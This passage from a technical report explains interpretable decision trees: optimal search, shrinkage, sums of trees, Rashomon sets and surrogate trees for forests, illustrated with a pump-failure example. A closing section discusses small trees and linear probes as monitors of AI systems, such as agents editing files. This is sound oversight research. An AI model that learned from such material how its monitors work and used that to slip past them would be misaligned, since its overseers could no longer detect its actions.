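where $\lambda$ is the price of one leaf. CART's pruning formula looks much the same, but CART applies it only to parts of the tree it has already grown. An optimal search considers every tree up to a given depth. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the trees for the valve tests have these costs:

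| Tree | Error | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Room temperature | 0.45 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Inlet valve, then outlet valve | 0.10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Room temperature, then both valves | 0.10 | 8 | 0.18 |

No program can build every possible tree for a realistic data set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four for only 20 yes-or-no features.

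Branch and bound avoids most of this work. The program stores the loss of the best tree it has found, here 0.14. For each partly built tree, it calculates a lower bound, meaning that no finished version can have a smaller loss. If the bound is above 0.14, the program discards all the finished versions at once.

Suppose a partly built tree splits on room temperature and makes the cool side a leaf that predicts no overheating. That leaf is wrong in 180 of the 800 tests, an error of 0.225. Any tree completed from this start has at least two leaves, so even if the rest of it made no mistakes, its error plus the penalty for leaves would be at least 0.245. The program can discard all such trees without examining the possible splits on the warm side.

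Cases with identical readings give another bound. A tree has to make the same prediction for all of them, so even the best prediction is wrong for the cases with the less common outcome. In the valve tests, any tree makes at least 80 mistakes, an error of 0.10. A tree with five leaves therefore has an objective value of at least 0.15, and the program can rule out all trees with more than four leaves.

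The program used in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) also stores the best subtree for each group of cases. Tests in a warm room with the inlet valve open form the same group whether the tree splits first on room temperature or on the valve, so the program finds that group's best subtree only once. It can find the best tree of depth four within minutes for 100,000 cases and about 250 yes-or-no features. A sensor with ten possible thresholds counts as ten features, so 250 features cover about 25 such sensors. Beyond a depth of five, the search quickly becomes too slow.

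Because failures are rare, the tree with the fewest unweighted errors has no splits and never sounds the alarm, so the plant has to weight missed failures more heavily than false alarms. If a missed failure counts as 49 errors, that tree scores 24,500, while a tree with a single split on vibration scores 9,500, from 100 missed failures and 4,600 false alarms. The pressure and temperature splits would not change any alarms, so any positive $\lambda$ removes them, and the plant loses the leaf that shows which pumps to inspect first.

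### How much optimal trees gain

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the answer depends mainly on whether both kinds of tree have the same size limit. They compared CART with optimal trees on 109 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, and tuned the size of both by cross-validation. The optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points at depths of three, four and five.

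Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. Optimal search is therefore most useful when the tree must be small. On one electricity dataset, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over 100.

More data does not remove the difference between CART and optimal search. When the researchers generated outcomes from a tree of depth three, optimal search recovered it perfectly with eight leaves once it had enough cases. Without a depth limit, CART also made no mistakes, but it used 11 leaves. With a depth limit of four, one level deeper than the true tree, its accuracy stopped improving at 98%. Once there is enough data to determine a greedy program's first split, more data does not change that split.

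Critics have argued that an exhaustive search is more likely to fit random quirks of the training data. This happened on small samples when the researchers did not tune the size of the optimal trees. With tuning, the optimal trees handled noise better than CART did. They also did best when trained to minimize classification errors directly. Greedy trees need a measure such as Gini impurity instead, because a useful first split often corrects no errors by itself.

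*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) found gains of similar size when it compared several programs on 18 data sets, using trees of depth five or less. DL8.5 searches for the tree with the lowest error within a depth limit, while GOSDT also penalizes each leaf. The paper's own program, TREVIS, trains a neural network to represent trees as points in a continuous space, where similar trees tend to lie close together. It then searches this space for trees with high scores and few leaves. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size.

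| Program | Mean F1 | Mean number of leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.832 | 11.9 |
| GOSDT | 0.841 | 11.1 |
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 8.9 |
| DL8.5 | 0.851 | 19.4 |

DL8.5 gained 1.9 points over CART but used more leaves, while TREVIS gained 0.9 points with three fewer leaves. Each data set had only one split into training and test cases, so small differences between programs may be due to chance. The type of search also matters. FLOW, another program for optimal trees, did not finish within its one-hour limit on 17 of the 18 data sets, and its average of 0.791 was worse than CART's.

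### Correcting the estimates in the leaves

A tree can also improve without any change to its splits. CART predicts the share of failures observed in each leaf, even if the leaf holds only ten cases. Hierarchical shrinkage, which Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, pulls each estimate toward those of the nodes above it. The new prediction for a leaf at depth $L$ is

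$$\bar y_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\bar y_l - \bar y_{l-1}}{1 + s/N_{l-1}},$$

where $\bar y_l$ is the share of failures in the node at depth $l$ on the path, $N_{l-1}$ is the number of cases in the node above it, and $s$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula starts from the overall average and adds the change at each split, reduced more if the split had few cases to work with. The analyst chooses $s$ by cross-validation.

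Suppose a small plant has 1,000 cases with five failures. High vibration occurs in 50 cases with four failures, and ten of those 50 also have low pressure, with three failures. The unadjusted tree predicts a risk of 30% in that last leaf. With $s = 100$, the prediction becomes

$$0.5 + \frac{7.5}{1 + 100/1{,}000} + \frac{22}{1 + 100/50} = 14.7\%.$$

At the original plant, where the same leaf has 1,000 cases, the same correction would lower the risk only from 28% to 27.6%.

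Adding imaginary cases with the average failure rate, as suggested earlier for leaves without failures, pulls each leaf's estimate directly toward the overall average. Agarwal and colleagues found that hierarchical shrinkage always predicted better than this simpler method. When the estimate for a small group of high-vibration pumps is unreliable, hierarchical shrinkage still uses what the tree has learned about high-vibration pumps in general. Mathematically, it is ridge regression with one feature for each split.

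For trees with 15 leaves, hierarchical shrinkage raised the AUC by an average of 6.2% for CART, 6.5% for pruned CART and 8% for C4.5, another greedy program. These are relative gains, so 6.2% would raise an AUC from 0.70 to 0.74. The method did not worsen predictions on any of the data sets, and it generally helped most on small ones.

The ROC-AUC can rise only if shrinkage changes the order of the leaves. For example, a leaf with two failures in four cases ranks above one with 300 failures in 1,000 until shrinkage lowers the smaller leaf's estimate. The original pump tree has enough cases in every leaf to keep the same order, so its ROC-AUC stays at 0.93. An auditor reads the same rules with or without shrinkage, but should also see the raw counts, because the shrunken predictions no longer equal the observed failure rates.

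### Adding up a few small trees

Even with optimal search or shrinkage, a single tree has to repeat an effect in every branch where it applies. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) avoids this repetition by adding up the predictions of several small trees. Suppose a pump gets one risk point for high vibration and another if its temperature is high and its pressure is low. A single tree has to check temperature and pressure separately for pumps with high and low vibration, which takes five splits. Two trees, one for each effect, need only three splits in total.

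The more effects there are, the more leaves we avoid by giving each effect its own tree. Three effects with four steps each need 64 leaves in a single tree, but only 12 in three separate trees.

The method, called FIGS, extends CART. At each step it calculates the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the model's current predictions. It then splits a leaf of an existing tree or starts a new tree, choosing whichever split best explains the residuals. It stops when the model reaches a limit on total splits. To predict the risk for a pump, one follows a path through each tree and adds up the values of the leaves at the ends of those paths.

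A sum with one tree per feature can also avoid the slow learning that Tan earlier proved for single trees. Its error can shrink as fast as that of methods designed for additive effects. The proof of this assumes that the features are independent and that the best structure for each tree is already known, but FIGS has to find that structure from data.

Tan and colleagues also tested FIGS on PECARN's data for children with possible brain injuries, which occurred in 0.9% of cases, and abdominal injuries, which occurred in 1.7%. A variant called G-FIGS builds separate models for children under two and older children. It trains each model on all the children but gives more weight to those who resemble that model's age group. The table shows the specificity of models with at most 16 splits at a given minimum sensitivity.

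| Model | Brain injury, 92% sensitivity | Brain injury, 98% | Abdominal injury, 92% | Abdominal injury, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 20.9% | 2.1% | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| FIGS | 23.8% | 0.4% | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| G-FIGS | 42.0% | 6.4% | 29.7% | 3.0% |

The sums of trees did much better than CART at 92% sensitivity, but no model was useful at 98%. The test sets had only about 75 brain injuries and 41 abdominal injuries, so 98% sensitivity allowed one missed brain injury and no missed abdominal injuries. A small model has few alarm settings, and if one setting misses one injury too many, the next may flag nearly every child. The PECARN rules still did far better, with a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity above 50% for brain injuries in their 2009 test.

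### When a sum of trees stops being readable

An auditor can list every prediction of a single tree by listing its leaves. When a model adds the outputs of several trees, each combination of leaves can give a different prediction. Three trees with four leaves each have only 12 leaves but can produce up to 64 different totals.

If each reading appears in only one tree, the auditor can see the effect of more vibration by checking the tree that contains it, whatever the other trees contribute. But FIGS allows vibration to appear in several trees at different thresholds, and the auditor then has to combine those trees to find out whether more vibration ever lowers the predicted risk.

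*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes RPTE, a program that grows shallow trees one after another. Once a tree has used a measurement, no later tree may use it. RPTE then discards the trees' provisional leaf values and fits a single penalized logistic regression, which gives each leaf a weight and sets some weights to zero. Measurements that no tree has used can enter the regression directly.

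Krishnamoorthy measures how much a person must read to check a whole model by adding up the conditions on every path. By this count, the pump tree has eight conditions and a full tree of depth four has 64. RPTE's models for 12 mostly medical data sets had 72 on average, about as many as the full tree. But the count ranged from 10 for a lupus data set with three features to 442 for seizure data with 178 features, and few people would read 442 conditions carefully.

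A sensible limit for a sum of trees is about 16 splits in total, with no reading used in more than one tree. Tan and colleagues found that 93% of 643 popular clinical decision tools have no more than 16 splits. This shows what doctors are willing to use, which may differ from what they can fully understand. If the sum has more splits, or if its trees share readings, the auditor will probably need the formal tools for checking forests.

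Some methods shorten an ensemble without making it readable. *Boosting Revisited* (Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) studied boosting methods that recalculate the weights of all the trees each time they add one. On 20 data sets, some of these methods matched or beat XGBoost when using shallow trees, and needed far fewer trees. However, the trees can still share features, so a shorter ensemble may have the same overlap problem.

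### Different trees with similar accuracy

Better training does not make the choice of tree stable. Suppose a pump's motor current rises and falls with the pump's vibration. A tree that splits on vibration catches 400 failures, and one that splits on current catches 398 with the same number of alarms. Changing a few training cases could put the second tree ahead, and an optimal search would then return it instead, even though the two are about equally good.

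Optimal search returns only the winner and hides how close the others were. The alternative is to list every tree that is nearly as good as the best. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $T^*$ is the best tree, the set contains every tree up to a given depth for which

$$C(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C(T^*),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. In the valve tests, the best cost is 0.14, so a tolerance of 10% admits trees that cost up to 0.154. Ten trees qualify. Two have four leaves and differ only in which valve they check first. The other eight add an unnecessary split on room temperature to one of those leaves.

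Arslan and colleagues note that on real data, the set can exceed $10^{12}$ trees with only ten features and a depth of four. Their program, SORTD, lists the trees in order of score, where lower is better, and can stop at any point. A tree's score is the sum of the scores of its left and right subtrees, so SORTD keeps a sorted list for each side and combines them only as needed. In their example, the two best left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees score 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree combines the first subtree from each list and scores 0.20. Replacing its right subtree with the second-best one gives 0.42, and doing the same on the left gives 0.50, so SORTD lists the tree that scores 0.42 next and saves the other for later. SORTD was up to 100 times as fast as the previous best program.

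PRAXIS, the program by Heile and colleagues, is faster still but may miss some trees. For each possible split, it quickly builds one good tree on each side and adds up their losses. If the total exceeds the limit for the Rashomon set, it drops the split. It can therefore drop a split that would have qualified with a better subtree, whereas branch and bound drops a split only when no tree below it can qualify. The shortcut works in the valve tests because once the program tries the inlet valve at the top, even greedy growth finds the outlet valve next. In the experiments by Heile and colleagues, PRAXIS regularly recovered almost the whole set in a small fraction of the time and memory that exact programs needed.

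A list of this kind lets the plant's engineers apply requirements that are hard to write into a formula. They could look for a tree that avoids an unreliable sensor or uses thresholds they already trust, and see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing it.

### Trees that look different but decide alike

All ten trees in the Rashomon set for the valve tests make the same predictions, so the set contains only one decision rule. Checking the valves in a different order doesn't change the predictions, and the extra split on temperature leads to two leaves with the same prediction.

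*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to remove such duplicates. The program runs each new tree on a short list of test cases that distinguishes all the trees kept so far. If the new tree's answers match those of an earlier tree, the program compares the two exactly. It either proves that they agree on every possible case or finds a case on which they differ and adds it to the list.

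The program also accounts for relationships between thresholds on the same feature. For example, a vibration above 7.1 must also be above 5. The table shows the average size of the Rashomon set before and after the program removed duplicates, for trees of depth three or less whose objective value was within 0.01 of the best.

| Data | Trees | Trees that decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 641 |
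| Wine quality | 6,936 | 436 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,267 |
| FICO (credit) | 8,086 | 752 |

Two trees can trigger the same alarms but give different risks. One pump tree might check vibration first and then pressure, while another checks pressure first, and vibration only if pressure is low. Both trigger the alarm when vibration is high and pressure is low. But the first tree gives pumps with high vibration and normal pressure a risk of 3%, whereas the second groups them with all other pumps at normal pressure. The plant could use either tree for the alarm, but the first is better for ranking pumps that don't set it off.

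### Does a large Rashomon set favor simple models?

McTavish and colleagues write that simple models are most likely to match black boxes when a data set has many near-optimal models. Rudin uses the same argument in her case for interpretable models. When many different models come close to the best accuracy, it is more likely that at least one of them is simple. Data sets with noisy outcomes often have many such models, because the noise keeps any one model from getting far ahead of the rest.

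The argument concerns all the models one might use, including complex ones, but a program such as SORTD counts only the small trees that come close to the best small tree. There may be thousands of those even when a forest is more accurate than all of them. Duplicates also inflate the count, by a factor of 20 for COMPAS. The plant still has to train a forest and compare it with the small tree to find out whether the tree is good enough.

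If the plant defined its Rashomon set by accuracy, with a tolerance of one percentage point, the pump tree and a tree that never sounds the alarm would count as equally good, even though only the pump tree catches any failures. The plant should define the set by cost instead.

Even with a sound Rashomon set, the choice of one tree from it may be arbitrary. When two trees disagree about a case with a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so two trees that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of cases. A court that used one of them to decide who gets bail could treat many defendants differently from a court that used the other, and neither court could justify its choice by better overall accuracy.

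A single tree from CART or an optimal search still has this problem, because equally good trees exist that no one has examined. Listing them at least shows which cases depend on the choice of tree, so a person can review those cases separately. The organization can also set a rule for choosing before it sees the list, such as picking the tree with the smallest difference in error rates between groups or the one that uses the fewest sensors. Others can then challenge the choice as a matter of policy.

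### The gap that remains

Krishnamoorthy compared RPTE on the 12 data sets with a random forest and other models, including RuleFit, which adds up simple rules taken from many trees. On one data set, about patients recovering from surgery, every model did worse than random guessing, and the forest had the lowest ROC-AUC, at 0.333. The table therefore also gives the average without that data set.

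| Model | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean without the surgery data | Mean number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPTE | 0.830 | 0.867 | 72 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 0.867 | 78 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 0.883 | 8,759 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 0.875 | 1,773 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.853 | 0.894 | 13,597 |

RPTE trailed the forest by 0.007 across all 12 data sets and by 0.017 without the surgery data. The difference was not statistically significant, but seven of the data sets had at most 209 cases, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The event occurred in at least one case in five in every data set, so these results don't show how RPTE would do on rarer events such as pump failures.

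The explainable boosting machine was the most accurate model on average, and it is also readable. Its 13,597 conditions come from counting every small step in its curves, but a person would look at the curves instead. An auditor who can accept curves in place of rules may not have to give up any accuracy on data like these.

With fewer than 15 splits, FIGS had a higher AUC than a forest of 100 trees on two of the six classification data sets that Tan and colleagues used for this test, one on credit and one on reoffending. Averaging 100 FIGS models, each trained on a different random sample, usually improved on a single model, and the resulting AUC was on average 0.013 higher than a random forest's. The gain from averaging suggests that instability still makes a small sum of trees somewhat less accurate, but the averaged model is too large to read.

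The evidence for single optimal trees is less direct, because van der Linden and colleagues did not include forests. Fidone and colleagues report scores for an ensemble of boosted trees, which they used to choose candidate thresholds. Its F1 averages 0.855 over their 18 data sets, compared with 0.851 for DL8.5's single trees. The single tree scored higher on nine data sets, lower on eight and the same on one. It trailed by at most 0.10, on a data set with 531 cases and nine classes. A well-tuned ensemble would probably lead by more than 0.004 on average. This one was probably less accurate than it could have been, since it scored 0.784 on the electricity data, which has more than 45,000 cases, while DL8.5's single tree scored 0.811.

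## Can one keep the forest and explain it with a small tree?

If the forest is still more accurate than the best small tree, the plant can train a small tree to imitate the forest. This is called a surrogate tree, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the forest. A surrogate can help experts find faults in a forest, but it can't show that the forest has none, and its fidelity may be lowest on the few cases that set off an alarm. The plant can also use the surrogate in place of the forest, and then fidelity matters much less than how many failures the tree catches.

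### Explanation or replacement

Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, describe two ways to use a small tree that approximates a forest. Experts can read the tree, and if its rules make sense, the organization uses the forest. Alternatively, the organization can discard the forest and use the tree. Some of the 17 industry experts interviewed for the paper preferred the second option where the law holds a firm accountable for each decision, as in credit scoring.

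If the forest makes the decisions and the tree only explains them, Rudin's objection to explaining a black box after the fact applies. The tree's explanation is false whenever the two models disagree, and even when they agree, the tree may use different features from the forest.

When the tree makes the decisions in place of the forest, its disagreements with the forest do harm only where the forest was right. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate that copied the forest perfectly would also copy its mistakes. The plant should therefore test a replacement tree against real failures, as it would any other model.

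### How 99% agreement can hide most of the alarms

Suppose the forest sounds the alarm in 1,000 of the plant's 100,000 cases, a surrogate sounds it in 600, and both sound it in only 300.

| Forest | Surrogate | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 300 | 200 |
| Alarm | No alarm | 700 | 85 |
| No alarm | Alarm | 300 | 80 |
| No alarm | No alarm | 98,700 | 135 |

The two models give the same answer in 99,000 cases, so the surrogate's fidelity is 99%. But the surrogate misses 70% of the forest's alarms, and the forest would not raise half of the alarms that the surrogate raises. A supervisor who uses the surrogate to find out why the forest sounded an alarm will usually find the pump in a leaf that predicts no alarm.

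A tree with no splits that never sounds the alarm would also have a fidelity of 99%. Burger therefore proposes comparing a surrogate with a trivial reference:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{surrogate})}{D(\text{reference})},$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference from the output of the model being explained. If an alarm counts as 1 and no alarm as 0, $D$ is simply the share of disagreements. It is 0.01 for both the surrogate and the tree with no splits, so the surrogate's skill is zero.

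Average fidelity can be misleading even when events are not rare. Burger fitted simple surrogates around individual predictions of a neural network. Measured against the network's average prediction as a reference, their mean skill was 0.74 over the whole surrounding region but only 0.26 close to the predictions they were meant to explain. *AtomEx* (2026) describes a surrogate with about 99% fidelity to an image classifier. Agreement was 99% to 100% on images that the classifier rejected by a wide margin but fell to between 51% and 80% on those it rejected more narrowly, although the latter group contained very few images.

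The surrogate in the table would work well as a replacement for the forest. It catches 280 failures with 600 alarms, while the forest catches 285 with 1,000. At the earlier prices for inspections, repairs and failures, the surrogate would cost the plant \$16.6 million and the forest \$16.75 million, even though the surrogate reproduces fewer than a third of the forest's alarms.

If the plant still relies on the forest to raise alarms, it should report how many of those alarms the surrogate reproduces and the fidelity of each leaf separately. *ReasonX* (2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction as the leaf for cases that reach it. If the surrogate has a single alarm leaf, that leaf's fidelity is 50%, compared with 99.3% for the other leaves together. An operator who sees the 50% knows not to treat that leaf's rule as the forest's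 reason for an alarm.

The plant can also train the surrogate on the forest's predicted risks instead of its alarms. If the alarm threshold is a risk of 20%, pumps with risks of 1% and 19% are both labeled "no alarm", and a surrogate trained on alarms can't learn the difference.

### Perfect fidelity and its price

A single tree can match a forest exactly, but it can be enormous. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Vidal and Schiffer, which shows how to convert any forest into the smallest tree that makes the same predictions. If nine trees each check a different warning sign and vote, a single tree that always gives the same answer needs 252 leaves, because it has to keep checking signs until it finds five present or five absent. With 99 signs, it needs about $10^{29}$ leaves.

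Real forests may be simpler than this, but the problem is common. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2024) note in *DeforestVis* that the depth of a surrogate tree grows rapidly when it has to imitate a complex model accurately. A tree small enough to read will therefore usually disagree with the forest for some inputs, and the people running the plant need to know which ones.

### Growing a surrogate on generated cases

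A surrogate has one advantage over an ordinary tree, which is that its training data need not run out. Nobody can say whether an invented pump would have failed, but the forest can give a prediction for it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used this to grow surrogates in five steps:

1. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs, as a rough model of which readings occur together.
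2. Start with a tree that has one leaf and predicts the forest's most common answer.
3. For each leaf, generate new inputs that satisfy every condition on its path, for example 1,000 of them, and run the forest on them.
4. Find the split of each leaf that most reduces the Gini impurity of the forest's answers.
5. Split the leaf with the largest reduction, generate new inputs for its two children, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit.

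Step 3 is the important one. An older method (Breiman and Shang, 1996) generates inputs for the whole tree and discards those that do not reach the leaf. It has to generate about 100,000 inputs to get 1,000 in a leaf that 1% of cases reach, so it runs short of data deeper in the tree.

Bastani and colleagues generate inputs inside the leaf directly. Suppose the leaf requires feature $i$ to lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$. They first choose one of the bell curves, with curve $j$ having a probability proportional to

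$$w_j \prod_i q_{ji},$$

where $w_j$ is the curve's share of all cases and $q_{ji}$ is the share of its values for feature $i$ that fall between the two limits. Multiplying the $q_{ji}$ together gives the share of the curve that lies inside the leaf. They then draw each feature from the part of the chosen curve between its two limits.

For example, suppose 95% of pumps are sound, with a mean vibration of 4, and 5% are worn, with a mean of 8. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5. Vibration exceeds 7.1 in only 1.9% of sound pumps, compared with 73% of worn ones. For the high-vibration leaf, the program should draw about two-thirds of its new inputs from the worn group, since 0.05 × 0.73 is about twice 0.95 × 0.019.

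Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of generated inputs increases, the surrogate approaches the tree that the same greedy method would build from unlimited data. This removes the errors that come from small samples, but a tree of the chosen size may still be too small to match the forest.

The invented inputs also have to be realistic. Burger generated inputs by adding bell-curve noise to census records, and about 73% of the generated inputs broke physical constraints, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. The method of Bastani and colleagues samples from a more flexible mixture of distributions, but it could still produce pumps with impossible readings. The forest would still make predictions for these pumps, and the surrogate might use its few splits to match them. The plant should discard impossible inputs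 and measure fidelity on real cases.

### What the method achieved in 2017

The 2017 paper compared its method with CART trained on the black box's answers for the original cases. Its method had higher fidelity in all 12 comparisons, which covered forests, neural networks and controllers. For forests, the gain was largest on the smallest data set, which had 97 prostate cancer patients. Fidelity there, measured by F1, was 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART. The gain was 0.012 or less on two larger medical data sets, so generated inputs seem to help most when real ones are scarce.

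The surrogates were also more stable than those from the older method. When the researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest with 20,000 inputs per node, pairs of trees had the same split at an average of 67% of their nodes, compared with 25% for the older method. The splits still differed at about a third of the nodes, so a reader should not attach much meaning to the exact position of a split.

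The diabetes forest shows why the first use of a surrogate can be valuable. Bastani and colleagues trained the forest on the records of 404 patients, then showed the surrogate to three physicians. One branch classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had nail fungus, abdominal pain or blood in the urine. The physicians knew of no reason these conditions would protect against diabetes. They suggested that patients with extra diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who had probably advised them on preventing diabetes.

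Records from 375 other healthcare providers supported this idea. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in those who had not seen a doctor in the past year than in those who had seen one once. If a hospital had used the forest to decide who needed preventive care, it might have withdrawn care from patients who were low risk only because they were receiving it. Similarly, an auditor of the pump forest could discover that crews already service hot pumps promptly.

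The physicians' discovery did not depend on the surrogate being highly faithful, because the researchers checked the discovery against the data. Bastani and colleagues also argue that if experts find nothing wrong with a faithful surrogate, the forest is probably free of serious bias too. This inference is much weaker, because a surrogate that misses 70% of the forest's alarms can look sensible while the forest raises many of those alarms for bad reasons.

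### A 2026 comparison of surrogates

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of turning a forest of 500 trees into a simpler model. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public data sets, 39 for predicting classes and 28 for predicting quantities. For reference, they also trained an ordinary CART tree on the real outcomes.

They measured fidelity in two ways. Prediction similarity is how closely the simple model's predictions match the forest's on new cases. Structural similarity is how closely the features it uses match those used by the forest's trees. They measured size by counting splits, conditions in rules, or coefficients.

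Only six of the methods could predict classes in the versions used. The table shows how those six performed on the public data sets, but its split counts come from the simulations.

| Method | How it simplifies the forest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inTrees | Selects rules from the forest's own paths and puts them in an ordered list | Best average rank for prediction similarity and for F1 on real outcomes |
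| CTree | Grows a tree on the forest's predictions, using statistical tests to choose features | Next best for prediction similarity, and best on the 13 data sets with the fewest features |
| OC-CART | Grows a CART tree on the forest's predictions | Close behind CTree, and best on the 13 largest data sets |
| MRT | Picks the most typical tree in the forest | Best structural similarity, but 25 to 76 splits |
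| ART | Builds a new tree that uses features much as the forest does | Smallest, with two to five splits |
| RuleFit | Adds up rules and linear terms fitted to the forest's predictions | Second for F1, but no results on two data sets |

The two kinds of fidelity often conflicted. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, as in the pump valve example. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best there but used different features, so its explanation of the forest would have been misleading. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

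For predicting quantities, the best method was SLIM, which fits a small formula in each leaf of a tree. It came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 data sets. It needed few splits, but an auditor would also have to read the formulas.

Several methods failed on some data sets. Node Harvest, which averages overlapping rules, gave no results on 15 of the 28 data sets with quantities. ART exceeded the 24-hour time limit every time on two large data sets. RuleFit failed on some data sets because a class had at most one case in the training data, which could easily happen when the class is a rare type of failure.

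The study gives little support for training a replacement tree on the forest's predictions instead of real outcomes. OC-CART had a higher F1 than the reference tree in a simulation of digit recognition, but the reference tree did better when the researchers added irrelevant features.

The results also don't carry over to rare alarms, because Mairhöfer and colleagues required each leaf of most surrogate trees to hold at least 10% of the training cases. If a forest sounds the alarm in 1% of cases, alarms can make up at most 10% of such a leaf, so every leaf would predict "no alarm". The tree would have a fidelity of 99% but never sound the alarm. To avoid this, the plant would have to allow much smaller leaves or give the forest's alarms more weight.

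Another option is to use more than one tree. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) sorted the trees of a forest into up to ten groups, represented each group by one tree, and averaged the results. Using more trees generally increased fidelity but left more to read.

### A tree that replaced a power-grid controller

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tested surrogates as replacements for the original model. They trained a neural network to run a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. The network could relieve an overloaded line by choosing from 219 actions that change how equipment connects inside a substation. They then trained a decision tree and a forest of 100 trees to imitate the network, using only moments when at least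 one line was above 85% of its limit.

The tree has a depth of 18 but only 100 leaves, so a person could read it in an afternoon. The forest has 190,628 nodes. The table shows how the controllers performed in 100 new episodes, each lasting up to three weeks (6,048 five-minute steps).

| Controller | Agreement with the network's first choice | Average steps before failure or the end | Episodes completed |
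|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree differed from the network's first choice in more than a fifth of the test cases, yet it kept the grid running longer than the network did and performed as well as the forest. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network's training was incomplete, and it sometimes picked a worse action at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same situation. The tree also learned only from moments of grid stress, when the choice of action matters most. A better-trained network might have outperformed the tree.

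The same tree would explain the network poorly, because the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An engineer who read the tree to learn why the network acted would get the wrong reasons, even where both chose the same action. The 78.3% is also hard to interpret without a trivial baseline to compare it with, because the network used two of its 219 actions far more than the rest. The largest leaf near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the cases and always recommends the most common action.

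### Overloads near a threshold

In one episode, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the overload did not count as a failure, and it does not show up in the average scores. Dmitruka and Freivalds take the spike as a sign that the tree may not distinguish finely enough between similar states of the grid. They did not trace the spike to a particular split.

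For example, suppose a tree changes the connections in a substation only when a line is above 95% of its limit. At 94% it does nothing, whether demand is falling or rising quickly. If demand jumps before the next step, the line may already be overloaded when the tree reacts. A split on the trend in demand would help, but the tree's limited number of leaves may all cover more common situations. Because the tree always responds the same way, it will repeat the mistake whenever the situation recurs.

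Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend four safeguards for real use:

- Filters that block dangerous actions, whatever the tree recommends.
- Contingency checks, which can test whether the grid would survive the loss of another line after the action.
- A way to detect when the tree's choice is uncertain.
- A switch to cautious operation when conditions differ from those in the training data.

These safeguards must work independently of the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds regard the tree as a candidate for use, perhaps as a decision aid for human operators, rather than as a controller certified as safe. Their grid is also small, so the results may not hold for a national network.

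The pump plant could add similar safeguards to a surrogate that replaces its forest. It could sound the alarm whenever vibration exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the tree predicts, and send a technician when a reading is outside the range of the training data or within the gauge's margin of error of a threshold.

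## Can a small tree monitor an AI system?

A small tree can monitor an AI system if it has features a person can understand, such as which files an agent edited. Researchers have built readable monitors of this kind, but mostly for common events, and with mixed results. Among monitors that take little compute, the usual choice is a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on the numbers inside a neural network. With any monitor, a setting that gives few false alarms in testing may give many more in use.

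The main obstacle is that people can understand a tree's rules only if they understand its features. A neural network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes an input, don't have names and units as a pump's vibration does, and a language model can have thousands of them in each layer. A tree of depth two could use them, but its alarm rule might be "activation 2,113 is above 0.37 and activation 845 is at most −1.2". An auditor could count the cases in that leaf, but no engineer could tell whether the rule makes sense.

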